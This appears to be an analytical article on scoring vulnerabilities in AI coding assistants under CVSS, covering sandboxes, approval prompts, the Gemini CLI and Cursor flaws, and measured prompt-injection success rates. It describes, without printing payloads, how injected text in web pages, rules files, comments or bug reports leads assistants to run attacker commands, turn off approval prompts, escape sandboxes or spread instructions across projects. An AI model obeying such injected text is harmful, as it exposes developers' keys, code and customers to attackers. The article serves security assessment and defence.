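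A scorer who chooses Changed should be able to name the boundary. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos as of 03/20/2026* (2026) compares NVD's scoring choices with those of Talos, Cisco's security research group. For one flaw, in a product unrelated to AI, NVD replaced Changed with Unchanged because it found "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." A vendor that leaves the sandbox out of its description could lose the higher score for the same reason.

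### Assistants with no isolation

An assistant that runs directly under the developer's account resembles the PDF reader. The operating system gives it the same permissions as everything else the developer runs, and the assistant has no users or protected folders of its own. If injected text makes it read a private key or delete a project, the harm is serious, but the operating system governs both the assistant and the affected files. Scope is therefore Unchanged, and the example flaw scores 8.8.

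Vendors and researchers can disagree about whether a boundary should exist, as they did over the code editor Cursor. The security firm LayerX found that any installed extension could read access keys that Cursor kept in a local database (The Hacker News, 2026). LayerX objected that Cursor enforced no boundary between extensions and the database. Cursor replied that the user had already installed the extension and granted it permissions, and that any program with access to local files could do much the same. LayerX's complaint about the design is fair, but it supports scoring Scope as Unchanged, because there was no boundary for an attacker to cross.

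The developer's remote services are harder to classify. A company's code repository is a subsequent system because it serves the whole team and has its own access rules. Under FIRST's version 4.0 specification, two systems count as one if the first serves only the second, or if its makers designed it for the second's exclusive use. FIRST also treats a web application and its database as one security scope if they share credentials. That example does not extend to the repository, even though the assistant often logs in to it with the developer's own credentials.

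Published scores for coding assistants often leave out damage to other systems. Microsoft chose Scope Unchanged for CVE-2025-53773, and GitHub rated all impact outside the vulnerable system as None for the Claude Code data leak.

### Assistants in a sandbox

Some assistants run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections those commands can reach. If injected text takes over the assistant but its commands stay in the sandbox, Scope is Unchanged and the losses may be smaller, because the attacker gets only what the sandbox holds. If a flaw lets the commands escape into the developer's account, Scope is Changed. This Scope choice is the easiest to defend because FIRST names sandboxes as boundaries.

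The CVSS base score rates a flaw, not the overall safety of the product, so it can seem unfair to vendors who build sandboxes. A flaw that lets an attacker run commands as the developer scores 8.8 if the product has no sandbox and 9.6 if it has one that failed, although the developer suffers the same harm. Without a sandbox, any injection that makes the assistant run a harmful command may be enough, whereas an attacker facing a sandbox also needs a way out of it. A customer who compared products by their highest score would miss this difference and might choose the less protected one.

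Scorers also have to decide whether to rate the sandbox escape alone. If any code already running in the sandbox with ordinary rights can exploit it, the vector string is AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H, which scores 8.8. If the injection that gets the attacker into the sandbox is also a vulnerability, the scorer can use FIRST's rule on chains to combine the injection's easier exploitability with the escape's impact, for a score of 9.6. A vendor who denies that prompt injection is a vulnerability would presumably publish only the 8.8.

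Cursor described CVE-2026-26268 as a sandbox escape. Cursor's agent could write Git settings that later made Git run an attacker's code automatically. The Hacker News reported a score of 8.1. Assaf Levkovich, a security researcher, attributed the flaw to the way Git's features interact once an agent runs Git by itself, rather than to Cursor's core logic. The flaw could still involve a change of Scope. If the sandbox was supposed to stop the agent from affecting anything outside it, and files written inside could trigger commands outside, then the boundary failed, whichever program ran those commands.

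The 8.1 alone doesn't show whether the scorer agreed. Under version 3.1, a network attack with High complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, Scope Unchanged and High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 8.1. Changing the attack vector to Local and the Scope to Changed also gives 8.1.

### Whether an approval prompt is a boundary

In many products, an approval prompt is the only barrier between injected text and the developer's account. The attack in CVE-2025-53773 turned these prompts off. If Microsoft had treated them as a security boundary, Scope would have been Changed and the flaw would have scored 8.6 instead of 7.8. GitHub scored Scope as Changed for CurXecute, the flaw that let Cursor's assistant create a sensitive settings file without the user's approval, while NVD scored it as Unchanged. GitHub gave no reason, but the missing approval is the most obvious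 candidate for a security boundary in its description of the flaw.

The argument for calling the prompt a boundary starts from FIRST's condition on the PDF reader. Many assistants keep lists of permitted commands and trusted folders, and ordinary program code enforces those lists by determining when the assistant must stop and ask the user. This is authorization in the plain sense, which a simple PDF reader lacks.

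The main objection to treating every prompt as a boundary is that it would inflate scores across the field. Missing checks are the most common flaw in the records for coding tools, and a missing check often means that the assistant acted without approval it should have asked for. Most of these flaws would cross a boundary if every prompt were one. The typical takeover of a developer's account would move from 8.8 to 9.6, though the attacker would gain nothing new. CVSS also already accounts for prompts, since FIRST lists accepting one as Active user interaction, so including it under Scope as well would count it twice.

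Defenders of the higher score can answer the double-counting objection. The User Interaction metric records a prompt only if the victim has to accept it for the attack to work. If the attack bypasses the prompt, the metric doesn't show that a protection failed. Developers also rely on that protection. Someone who would never let a web page run commands may let an assistant read web pages precisely because it is supposed to ask first.

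But the reply doesn't identify a second system that suffers harm. The assistant and the files it damages are on the same machine, under the same account, and the developer could have approved the same action at any time. The attacker used what FIRST describes as a valid path across the boundary, but without permission. The three High impact ratings already record what the attacker gained, so Unchanged is the better default for Scope.

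The argument for scoring Scope as Changed is strongest when the user can't lift the restriction. For example, a company's administrator might limit the assistant to a few commands and leave the developer no way to approve others in the assistant. The assistant then looks more like FIRST's web application, and injected text that gets past the limit has broken a rule that allows no exceptions. Even then, Changed is debatable if the developer can run the forbidden commands in an ordinary terminal.

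### Assistants in automated build systems

Teams also run assistants in build systems, which test and package code automatically, often whenever someone proposes a change. The assistant may review the change or sort incoming bug reports. If an outsider's contribution starts the job, User Interaction is None, and the example flaw's score begins at 9.8.

A build job often runs on a temporary machine that the build system destroys when the job ends, so an attacker who wrecks the machine does little lasting damage. The job's access tokens for the code repository and other services are a more valuable target. On a developer's laptop, High ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability are easy to justify, but a change of Scope is doubtful. In a build system, the change of Scope is easier to justify and the three High ratings are harder, because the worst damage happens on other systems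 with their own access rules.

The possible damage depends on the job's permissions. A careful team would let a job that labels bug reports change labels and nothing else, whereas a job that publishes releases can alter what customers install. Under the reasonable worst case rule, a scorer may assume generous permissions if they are common, but may not treat every job as one that publishes releases.

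### The Gemini CLI flaw

Gemini CLI is Google's coding assistant for the terminal, and a companion tool runs it in GitHub's build system. In April 2026, Google disclosed a flaw in both that scored 10.0, the highest possible. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted its project folder and loaded settings from it. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the example of a job that reviews changes submitted by users. An attacker could put a malicious settings file in the project folder and run commands on the machine hosting the assistant. According to The Hacker News, Novee Security, one of the firms that reported the flaw to Google, wrote that the commands ran before the assistant's sandbox had started.

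Google's flaw has a 10.0 under both CVSS 3.1 and CVSS 4.0, from different dates, and accounts differ over which version the score belongs to. The advisory, which OSV dates to 24 April, has a version 3.1 string that scores 10.0. It matches the example flaw's string except that User Interaction is None (UI:N) and Scope is Changed (S:C). The flaw had no CVE identifier at that point. Google Cloud published a record for it, CVE-2026-12537, on 24 June, and MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows only a version 4.0 string there, which also scores 10.0. This string matches the example flaw's version 4.0 string except that User Interaction is None and all three losses on subsequent systems are High (SC:H/SI:H/SA:H). The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) was therefore correct about the CVE record when it described the rating as "CVSS v4 10.0" on 29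 June.

Kovacs states in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* that this attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. Gemini CLI read a file it should not have trusted and acted on it, much as Claude Code ran a project's code before its user had accepted the trust prompt. The attack would have worked just as well against a model that refused every harmful instruction. The flaw with the maximum score is thus an ordinary software flaw, as is the one scored 9.8 at the top of the prompt injection category.

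Google's advisory also covers a second weakness, and exploiting this one does depend on the model. In a mode that approves every action automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the owner's list of permitted commands, so text injected through a bug report could make it run others. The CVE record describes only the settings file, and Google Cloud scored that 10.0 without the second weakness. Some headlines suggest otherwise. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* links the 10.0 to prompt injection, understandably, because the advisory gives one score for both weaknesses.

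Google has a good but not conclusive case for Scope Changed. The error was in the program that launches the sandbox, and FIRST notes that scope-changing flaws are usually in the component that creates or controls the boundary. Running commands before the sandbox exists defeats its purpose, just as breaking out of it would. However, the launcher already ran on the host with the host's permissions, so a strict reader could say that the attacker crossed no boundary. For a job that used no sandbox, only the harm to outside services could justify Changed.

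Damage beyond the assistant raises the score less than one might expect. The flaw would still score 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 with Scope Unchanged, and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 with no harm to other systems.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 10.0 and a CVSS 3.x score of 7.8, without naming the source of the 7.8. The patching firm Action1 gives both scores in *CVE-2026-12537* and lists a Local attack vector, Low complexity, no privileges and required user interaction. With those four values, a score of 7.8 is possible only if Scope is Unchanged and the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all High. Microsoft used the same vector string for CVE-2025-53773.

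The Local rating for attack vector is defensible, because a separate program normally downloads the project before Gemini CLI reads it. The Required rating for user interaction is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that the flaw affects only unattended runs. Changing user interaction to None would raise the score from 7.8 to 8.4, and also changing Scope to Changed would raise it to 9.3.

Google's fix makes unattended runs ignore a folder's settings until someone marks the folder as trusted. Owners can restore the old behaviour with a setting, but Google tells those who process outsiders' contributions to follow its security guidance before using the setting. If an owner ignored that advice and the same attack succeeded, Google could call the configuration unreasonable under FIRST's guide. The behaviour, which scored 10.0 when it was the default, might then receive no score because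 the owner had chosen it.

### Poisoned packages and self-spreading instructions

Novee's researchers warned that an attacker could use tokens stolen through Gemini CLI to access other systems, and could use a build pipeline to start a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code reaches customers inside software they trust. Hackread reported that Pillar Security made a similar claim about Google's own Gemini CLI repository, which has more than 101,000 stars on GitHub.

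FIRST's wording leaves room for argument over how much of this a score should include. Its version 4.0 specification refers to the "direct consequence" of an attack and, in the same sentence, to "downstream impact" on subsequent systems. It then limits scorers to a "reasonable, final outcome" that they are confident the attacker can achieve. (In the version 4.0 guide, the string printed for the stolen administrator password rates Availability High and Confidentiality None, although the text counts only the loss of confidentiality.)

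Suppose an attacker uses the example flaw to poison a software package that other developers install. The attacker first runs commands on the developer's machine, then uses the developer's saved login to change the code in the company's repository. For the attack to reach customers, the company must then release the altered code without noticing, and customers must install it. A scorer can be confident about the first step and often about the second, unless the company requires a colleague to approve each change, but the remaining steps depend on what other people do.

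In most cases, it therefore makes sense to count damage to the repository but nothing beyond it. Counting the repository would raise the example flaw to 9.3 under version 4.0, with one High rating for the integrity of a subsequent system, or to 9.6 under version 3.1. A scorer could go further for a build job that can publish releases by itself, because nobody else has to approve the poisoned version. Pillar's claim about Google's repository may involve such a job, but it concerns one project's permissions, and a base score has to reflect how people typically deploy the product.

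Stopping early has little effect on the score. If the scorer also counted the customers and rated all three losses on other systems High, the example flaw's version 4.0 score would rise only from 9.3 to 9.4. One set of ratings covers every subsequent system, so a flaw that alters a single repository can receive the same score as one that infects ten thousand customers. The Gemini CLI flaw was already at 10.0, the maximum, so further victims could not have raised its score.

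Self-spreading instructions fit CVSS even less well. In principle, injected text could make an assistant copy that text into every project it can write to, and the assistants of other developers who opened those projects could do the same. Each new victim would be attacked through the flaw in their own copy of the product. The base score rates one use of the flaw against one target, so it would include at most the harm that the first attack does to other systems. Even that harm would count only if the scorer had good evidence that the copying worked.

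CVSS version 4.0 has an optional metric called Automatable, which records whether attackers can automate an attack across many targets, but it does not affect the score. Google Cloud left it undefined for the Gemini CLI flaw. CISA answered "yes" to a similar question in its own part of the flaw's CVE record.

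## Attacks that work only some of the time

The Gemini CLI attack would have worked whatever the model did. The example flaw does harm only if a model obeys the hidden text, and its score of 8.8 assumes that the model reliably does. A scorer who doubts this can rate Attack Complexity High, which replaces the weight 0.77 with 0.44:

$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 = 1.62$$

$$5.87 + 1.62 = 7.49 \rightarrow 7.5$$

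CVSS version 4.0 has two metrics that can record uncertainty about whether an attack will succeed, Attack Complexity and the newer Attack Requirements. Using either metric or both gives the same score.

| Example flaw | 3.1, Complexity Low | 3.1, Complexity High | 4.0, Complexity Low and Requirements None | 4.0, Complexity High or Requirements Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gives the assistant a task | 8.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
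| The assistant works unattended | 9.8 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

If an attack on an unattended assistant is unreliable, CVSS 3.1 lowers the score by 1.7 points to 8.1, which moves the flaw from "critical" to "high", while CVSS 4.0 lowers it by only 0.1 to 9.2, which is still "critical". The security firm Checkmarx got the same two scores for an ordinary flaw that an attacker can exploit only by winning a race condition.

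### The argument from constancy

A more radical objection is that neither 8.8 nor 7.5 describes anything real, because the flaw has no constant exploitability to score. FIRST defines the base metrics as qualities of a flaw that are "constant over time and across user environments", but whether a model follows injected text varies from run to run and depends on the attacker's wording and the model version.

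CVSS can score attacks whose results vary between runs. The objection is right that the scorer's answer has to stay constant, but that answer can stay constant while outcomes vary. A die has a fixed one-in-six chance of landing on six, even though nobody can predict the next throw. CVSS has long scored race conditions, where the same attack succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 05/10/2025* (2025) includes a flaw whose complexity NVD raised from Low to High, giving only "Race Condition identified" as the reason.

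Variation in wording isn't much of an obstacle either, because the attacker chooses the wording. Scorers must assume a well-informed attacker, so the relevant text is the best one that attacker would write.

Changes to the model are harder to account for, because a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the program. The odds of winning a race condition depend largely on the program and the machine, and a vendor who changes the program normally gives it a new version number. FIRST puts properties that change over time, such as exploit maturity, in a separate group of metrics, but none of them measures how readily a model follows an attacker's instructions.

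Defenders of CVSS can reply that the flaw is the missing check, and that the flaw remains until someone adds the check to the code. The records for Cursor support this view. NVD's *CVE-2025-54132* (2025) describes a flaw that let diagrams in Cursor's chat window load images from an attacker's server and send data out. According to the description, a malicious or hallucinating model might also trigger it. In an advisory on CurXecute quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor called the injection "a separate prompt injection vulnerability" that an attacker would have to chain with the missing approval.

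That reply shows that there is a constant flaw to score, but not how hard the flaw is to exploit, because the attacker still reaches the missing check through the model. FIRST's rule for chains supports this, since the scorer takes the exploitability values from the step that lets the attacker in, which here is the injection.

Scorers can easily skip this step. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies CVSS to attacks on a medical assistant built on a language model. For prompt injection, it starts with five published vulnerabilities that could give an attacker control over what reaches the model. Four have Low attack complexity and one has High, so the majority is Low. This method does not account for how often the model would then obey the attacker.

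### How often injections succeed

The most recent measurement, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), collected 43 injections that people had planted on GitHub and replayed them against five current models, including three of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. Each model gave one response per attack and had only mock tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast model, did so in about one in five cases, mostly when acting as an agent that sorts incoming bug reports. Small models are a natural choice for that job because the agent runs on every new report.

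The four perfect records are encouraging, but they may overstate resistance. Claude Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of its 43 raw runs, and Claude Opus in 22, so some of their apparent resistance may reflect missing answers. Zero successes in 43 tries is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, if the attacks are a fair sample. An attacker with a particular target would probably write something more effective than the average text found on GitHub.

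*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that tested AI agents against repeated attacks. The success rate, meaning successful attacks divided by chats started, was 2.51% for coding tasks, 3.13% for agents operating a computer and 4.82% for agents using other tools. All models showed a roughly linear trend, which the paper interprets as evidence that even the more robust ones remain susceptible under sustained pressure. The paper suggests that coding agents did better because its coding scenarios came from authentic transcripts, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training.

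The 2.51% success rate may be too low for CVSS purposes because, in some scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. A developer's files are just as exposed when the agent mentions what it has done.

Other measurements from 2026 are much higher. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 19 models and 40 tasks, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when fixed checks did. Success also varied substantially between tasks.

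*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robot arms, and no model refused anything. Indirect injection succeeded in 81.82% to 90.91% of cases across five combinations of model and reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before acting. Those percentages match nine and ten successes out of eleven, so the range may reflect a difference of only one case. Over all types of attack, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 72.22% at low effort to 94.29% at high effort. Reasoning effort, which a user can change, may therefore matter as much as the choice of model, though probably less for injection than for the other attacks in the test.

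Some of the attacks that succeed most often cause milder harm. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in the surrounding code led ten code models to write insecure code in 77.4% to 92.3% of completions, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for ordinary tasks. The models ran no commands, so a developer would still have to accept the code before it could hurt anyone.

### *Your AI, My Shell*

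*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an older study, but the closest to the example flaw. The researchers wrote 314 injections covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. They planted each one in a coding rules file, which tells an assistant how to write code for a project. Developers often download these files from strangers. With approval prompts off, a script opened the project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, asked the assistant to restructure the code according to the rules and logged every command the assistant ran. Across five projects, Cursor's Auto mode, which picks a model automatically, ran the attacker's command in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests.

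On one of the projects, the researchers compared editors and models:

| Editor | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 69.1% | 76.8% | 83.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 52.2% | 41.1% | – |

Gemini followed the attacker's instructions more often than the other model in Cursor, but less often in Copilot. The success rate therefore depends on both the model and the editor, so a scorer can't apply one rate for a model to every product that uses it.

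The measurement looks sound. Liu and colleagues checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand and found that their software identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran the intended command, even if the command didn't finish, but 89.6% of the successful attacks did everything the attacker wanted.

The rates are still probably too high for the example flaw. An assistant is supposed to follow a rules file, and the script's request also told it to do so, but a web page has no such authority. The models also date from the first half of 2025. Even so, anyone scoring Cursor on this evidence in 2025 would have had little reason to rate attack complexity High because of the model.

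### What one success in ten means

Suppose an injection succeeds one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in twenty is:

$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$$

Seven attempts give a better than even chance of success. At the competition's 2.51% success rate, twenty attempts give a 40% chance and a hundred give 92%. An attack that usually fails can still be almost certain to work eventually if the attacker can keep trying.

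Repeated attempts may not be independent, though. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the text works one time in ten on every developer's machine, or that it always works on one machine in ten and never on the rest because of differences in the model, editor or project. In the second case, twenty attempts against one randomly chosen developer have the same 10% chance of success as a single attempt.

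The published studies can't easily separate these possibilities, because Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, as did *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. But there are signs of fixed differences. Of the 38 injections meant to gain higher privileges, 33 succeeded in three of Liu and colleagues' projects, but only 17 and 20 did in the other two. Running each injection twenty times on the same setup would show how much of the variation is chance.

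A failed attempt can also affect later ones. Claude Sonnet flagged the injection in 24 of the 43 replays in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, and a developer who reads such a warning can delete the injected text. If each failed attempt had a 50% chance of ending the attack, the attacker's overall chance of success would be about 18%, however many attempts they had planned. But an attacker who sees what fails can improve the wording, making later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

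An attacker may not need to try more than once against any developer, because one poisoned file can reach many of them. If 1,000 developers' assistants read the file and each has a 10% chance of obeying the instructions in it, the expected number of victims is 100. This average is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the spread around it can differ. If the outcomes are independent, the number of victims will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If all the developers use the same model and it always responds to the text in the same way, there is a 10% chance of 1,000 victims and a 90% chance of none. Real cases probably fall between these two, since developers use different assistants and give them different tasks.

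The CVSS base score rates an attack on one target, so it doesn't account for how many developers the attack can reach. A prompt injection that works one time in ten gets the same score whether it is on a page that one developer reads or in a file that thousands download.

### Whether a model's refusal makes an attack complex

In CVSS 4.0, FIRST defines Attack Complexity as the "measurable actions" an attacker must take to get past built-in security measures. The rating is High when the attack depends on doing so or on obtaining a secret specific to the target, and Low when the attacker needs to do neither and "can expect repeatable success".

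The definition doesn't clearly cover an injection that works one time in ten, with only chance in its way. Such an injection gives the attacker no repeatable success, so its Attack Complexity isn't quite Low, but it requires no evasion, so it isn't High either. FIRST says in the same definition that complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. The most sensible reading is that "repeatable" means the attacker has no new defence to beat each time, and that Attack Requirements covers luck. Checkmarx scored its race condition this way, with Attack Complexity Low and Attack Requirements Present.

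But these attacks may not fail by chance alone, because AI developers train models to refuse injected instructions. That training looks like a built-in security measure. It resembles the random arrangement of a program's memory, one of FIRST's examples of a measure that makes attack complexity High. Both make attacks unreliable without fixing the underlying flaw.

FIRST's text contains a good argument against this. Under the Attack Complexity definition, an attacker who does nothing to overcome the security measure "will always fail", whereas under Attack Requirements, the attack "may succeed only occasionally or not succeed at all". If plainly worded instructions work one time in ten, the attacker has succeeded without overcoming anything, which fits Attack Requirements. This is the test scorers have, though it is perhaps too strict, since an attacker can occasionally defeat randomised memory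 by guessing.

Attackers sometimes work around a model's training. Liu and colleagues removed openly hostile words from their injections because they expected those words to trigger safety mechanisms. This took some manual editing, but they could then use the same text against every editor and model. FIRST associates Low complexity with attacks that need no "target-specific circumvention", and a rewording that can be reused against every target seems to meet that description.

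A rating of High would be defensible for a product on which ordinary injections always fail and only carefully disguised ones succeed. A vendor who claims this should publish the tests, because outsiders can't see how a model was trained or tell whether it deliberately refused an injection or just happened to stay on task. A filter written in ordinary code is easier to trust. When *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* removed hidden comments before the models read the text, compliance fell to zero, but the filter also deleted every legitimate hidden instruction.

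Version 3.1 has no separate metric for how reliably an attack works. Google Cloud reproduces the version 3 wording, under which attack complexity is High if an attacker can't carry out the attack "at will" and must put measurable effort into preparing or executing it. An injection that works one time in ten meets the first condition but arguably not the second, since the attacker may only have to leave the text on a page and wait. Race conditions count as High in version 3.1, which is a precedent for rating an unreliable injection High too and scoring the example flaw 7.5.

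NVD would probably disagree. When it changed GitHub's attack complexity ratings from High to Low, its analysts looked for race conditions, secrets and network position, but not for an unreliable model. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) applies the same test to a flaw in another company's product, so NVD uses the test beyond GitHub's records. Neither GitHub nor NVD said whether the model was a factor in their disagreement over CurXecute's attack complexity.

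### Whether chance is an attack requirement

FIRST defines Attack Requirements as the "deployment and execution conditions or variables" of the vulnerable system that make an attack possible. The randomness in a model's output fits this definition well. Models usually pick each word partly at random to produce better text, not to block attacks, and the attacker can't control the outcome. The attacker may need to try an injection several times against one target, as with a race condition.

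A scorer could object that Attack Requirements is None if the attack works "under all or most instances of the vulnerability". If "most" means more than half of all attempts, four of the five combinations that Liu and colleagues compared would be None and only Copilot with Gemini, at 41.1%, would be Present. But "instances" more naturally means installations of the product, and a strict 50% cut-off would give too much weight to small differences between tests. Present is still hard to justify for an attack that succeeds four times in five.

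GitHub's scores for Claude Code fit this reading, though GitHub hasn't explained them. It rated Attack Requirements as Present for the data leak through Hugging Face pages, which depends on the model following injected text. It chose None for a flaw that doesn't depend on the model, where a project's code ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. With None, the data leak would have scored 7.1 (high) instead of 6.0 (medium).

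Version 4.0 gives 7.7 whether a model's refusal is treated as a defence or as luck, so users need to decide only whether the attack is reliable enough for the full 8.7. FIRST offers no threshold for this. The score also can't show how unreliable an attack is, so an injection that works 1% of the time and one that works 40% of the time would both get 7.7.

### When the vendor changes the model

A published score doesn't change when the vendor replaces the model. MITRE's record for CurXecute lists every Cursor version below 1.3.9 as affected and doesn't name a model. Two developers with the same version of an assistant could be using different models, and in Cursor's Auto mode, the model may change from one task to the next.

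FIRST's closest guidance is an example in its version 4.0 guide, in which a flaw has Low attack complexity on an old operating system and High attack complexity on a newer one with better built-in protection. Models aren't on FIRST's list of things that can justify separate scores, but they affect the attack in much the same way, so the rule that a single published score must be the highest can reasonably be applied to them. If an assistant lets users choose between a model that usually follows injected instructions and one that usually refuses, its single version 3.1 score should be 8.8, not 7.5.

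Replacing the obedient model with one that refuses every injection in the vendor's tests doesn't fix the flaw. The product still lacks the check, and a better-worded injection or a return to the old model would expose the flaw again. FIRST allows a score of 0 when a product contains a flawed software library but never calls the faulty part. That rule doesn't carry over, because anyone can check that a program never calls a function, whereas no number of failed injections can prove that a model will never obey one. Four perfect records of 43 refusals each can't rule out a success rate of 7%, which would give an attacker about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. A lower score may be justified, but the record should stay open until the vendor adds the check.

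A model change is more dangerous when it makes attacks succeed more often. A vendor may switch to a smaller model to save money or to answer faster, and the one model that followed injected instructions in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* was small and fast. If the CNA had rated complexity High because the previous model usually refused such instructions, the published 7.5 would be too low after the switch. No new software version would alert security teams, and the CNA would have to notice the switch and publish a new vector string.

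Rating Attack Complexity Low and Attack Requirements None from the start keeps the score from becoming wrong when the vendor changes models, because the score describes the missing check and assumes the model follows the attacker's instructions. The score does overstate how easily an attacker can exploit a product with a resistant model. The vendor can publish the measured success rate next to the score, with the model's name, the date and the number of attempts, and update them whenever the model changes.

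## From a severity score to a priority for repair

After reading a published score, a security team still has to decide how soon to install the fix. The base score measures severity, and even a 9.8 doesn't mean that an attack is likely. The calculation assumes that an attacker already has a working exploit, but according to FIRST, only 3% to 5% of CVE records have a known exploit.

A high score is also a poor guide to which flaws attackers will choose. *Prioritizing patching*, Wixey's 2024 article for the security firm Sophos, describes a study of more than 28,000 flaws scored under version 3. Flaws scored 7 were the most likely to have exploits, and those scored 10 were less likely to have them than those scored 8 or 9. The sample wasn't limited to AI tools, so the pattern could differ for coding assistants.

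### The metrics that customers fill in

CVSS has two optional groups of metrics that change the score. Threat metrics cover what attackers are currently doing, and environmental metrics cover how one organisation uses the product. FIRST leaves both to the customer because a vendor can't know how each customer has set up the product.

Version 4.0 has a single threat metric, Exploit Maturity. Its value is Attacked if someone has reported attacks or if tools that simplify the attack exist. It is Proof-of-Concept if exploit code is public but neither of those conditions holds, and Unreported if there is no public code either. Version 3.1 has a similar metric, which multiplies the score by a fixed weight. For proof-of-concept code the weight is 0.94, so the example flaw drops by half a point:

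$$8.8 \times 0.94 = 8.27 \rightarrow 8.3$$

Version 3.1 also has threat metrics for whether a fix exists and how certain the report is. Setting all three threat metrics to their lowest values still leaves the example flaw at 7.0, which is "high". In version 4.0, FIRST dropped those two metrics and gave Exploit Maturity more influence, in response to concerns that many base scores were too high. The example flaw's version 4.0 score falls from 8.7 to 7.4 if only proof-of-concept code exists, and to 6.3 if nobody has reported an exploit.

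The environmental metrics let a customer replace any base answer with one that fits its own installation. They also include three security requirements, which record how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the organisation. Under version 3.1, the example flaw falls to 6.9 on the student's laptop if the student rates all three requirements Low, but it stays at 8.8 for the bank even if the bank rates them all High, because the impact figure is already at its limit. The score for a flaw that only leaks data can still rise, from 6.5 to 8.3 for an organisation that rates its confidentiality requirement High. This partly makes up for the base score, which doesn't distinguish one serious leak from another.

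If the customer leaves these metrics blank, FIRST's version 4.0 uses the worst case, which is Attacked for Exploit Maturity and High for each security requirement. A company that never fills them in therefore ranks its repairs as though attackers were exploiting every flaw and every machine were vital. Blanks also leave the score unchanged in version 3.1, but a blank security requirement there counts as Medium.

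Microsoft fills in the threat metrics itself. For CVE-2025-53773, the Copilot flaw that let injected text turn off the approval prompts, STAR Labs lists Microsoft's values as no proven exploit, an official fix and a confirmed report. Together these values reduce the score from 7.8 ("high") to 6.8 ("medium"). But exploit-intel.com's *CVE 2025 53773* links to a public write-up of the attack and labels it an exploit. If that counts as proof-of-concept code, the adjusted score is 7.0, which is "high". Microsoft's exploit rating may have been right when it published the advisory, but somebody has to keep such ratings up to date.

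Exploit maturity is also hard to judge when the exploit is a paragraph of English. Version 3.1's definition of proof-of-concept code includes attacks that a skilled attacker would have to modify substantially. An injection copied from a researcher's blog may need almost no modification, although it may work only some of the time. A scorer could reasonably rate it as functional rather than proof-of-concept, which would give the example flaw a score of 8.6.

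### The same flaw in two organisations

Suppose two organisations use the assistant with the example flaw. At the first, the assistant runs on the developer's own machine with the developer's full rights. All the base answers hold, so the score stays at 8.8.

The second organisation runs the assistant in an isolated container, a closed-off environment with its own files, and keeps no secrets there. An attacker can still run commands but finds little worth reading or changing, and the organisation can discard a broken container and start another. Its analyst lowers Confidentiality and Integrity to Low and Availability to None:

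$$6.42 \times [1 - (1 - 0.22)(1 - 0.22)(1 - 0)] = 2.51$$

$$2.51 + 2.84 = 5.35 \rightarrow 5.4$$

The table also shows what happens if the organisations record that proof-of-concept code exists.

| Organisation | 3.1, maturity blank | 3.1, proof of concept | 4.0, maturity blank | 4.0, proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full developer rights | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Isolated container without secrets | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.1 |

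The 5.4 score also depends on what the container holds and whether anyone reviews the code that leaves it. Developers use an assistant to change code, and those changes eventually leave the container. If nobody reviews them before release, an attacker can use the assistant to alter what customers install, so Integrity should stay High and the score is 7.1. Confidentiality should stay High if the container holds valuable private code and the attacker has a way to send it out, which also gives 7.1 if Integrity is Low.

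Rating Availability as None is also debatable. FIRST expects an analyst to choose Low when spare capacity takes over from a failed system, because some interruption is still possible. If Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability are all rated Low, the example flaw scores 6.3.

Customers have a lot of freedom to adjust scores. In one series of examples, FIRST lowers a flaw's score from 9.3 to 0.1 by combining several protections with the absence of any reported exploit. A team under pressure to close tickets could abuse that freedom. FIRST recommends checking that a protection works before lowering a score for it, and suggests documenting the change and perhaps having management approve it.

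### Which settings justify which change

The settings that matter most for a coding assistant are whether it approves its own actions, what it can reach over the network, and which services it is connected to. The table starts from the example flaw and changes one thing at a time under CVSS version 3.1.

| How the organisation runs the assistant | Metric it can change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended, with automatic approval | User Interaction to None | 9.8 |
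| Connected to services that an attacker could damage through it | Scope to Changed | 9.7 |
| With a developer present, with or without automatic approval | None | 8.8 |
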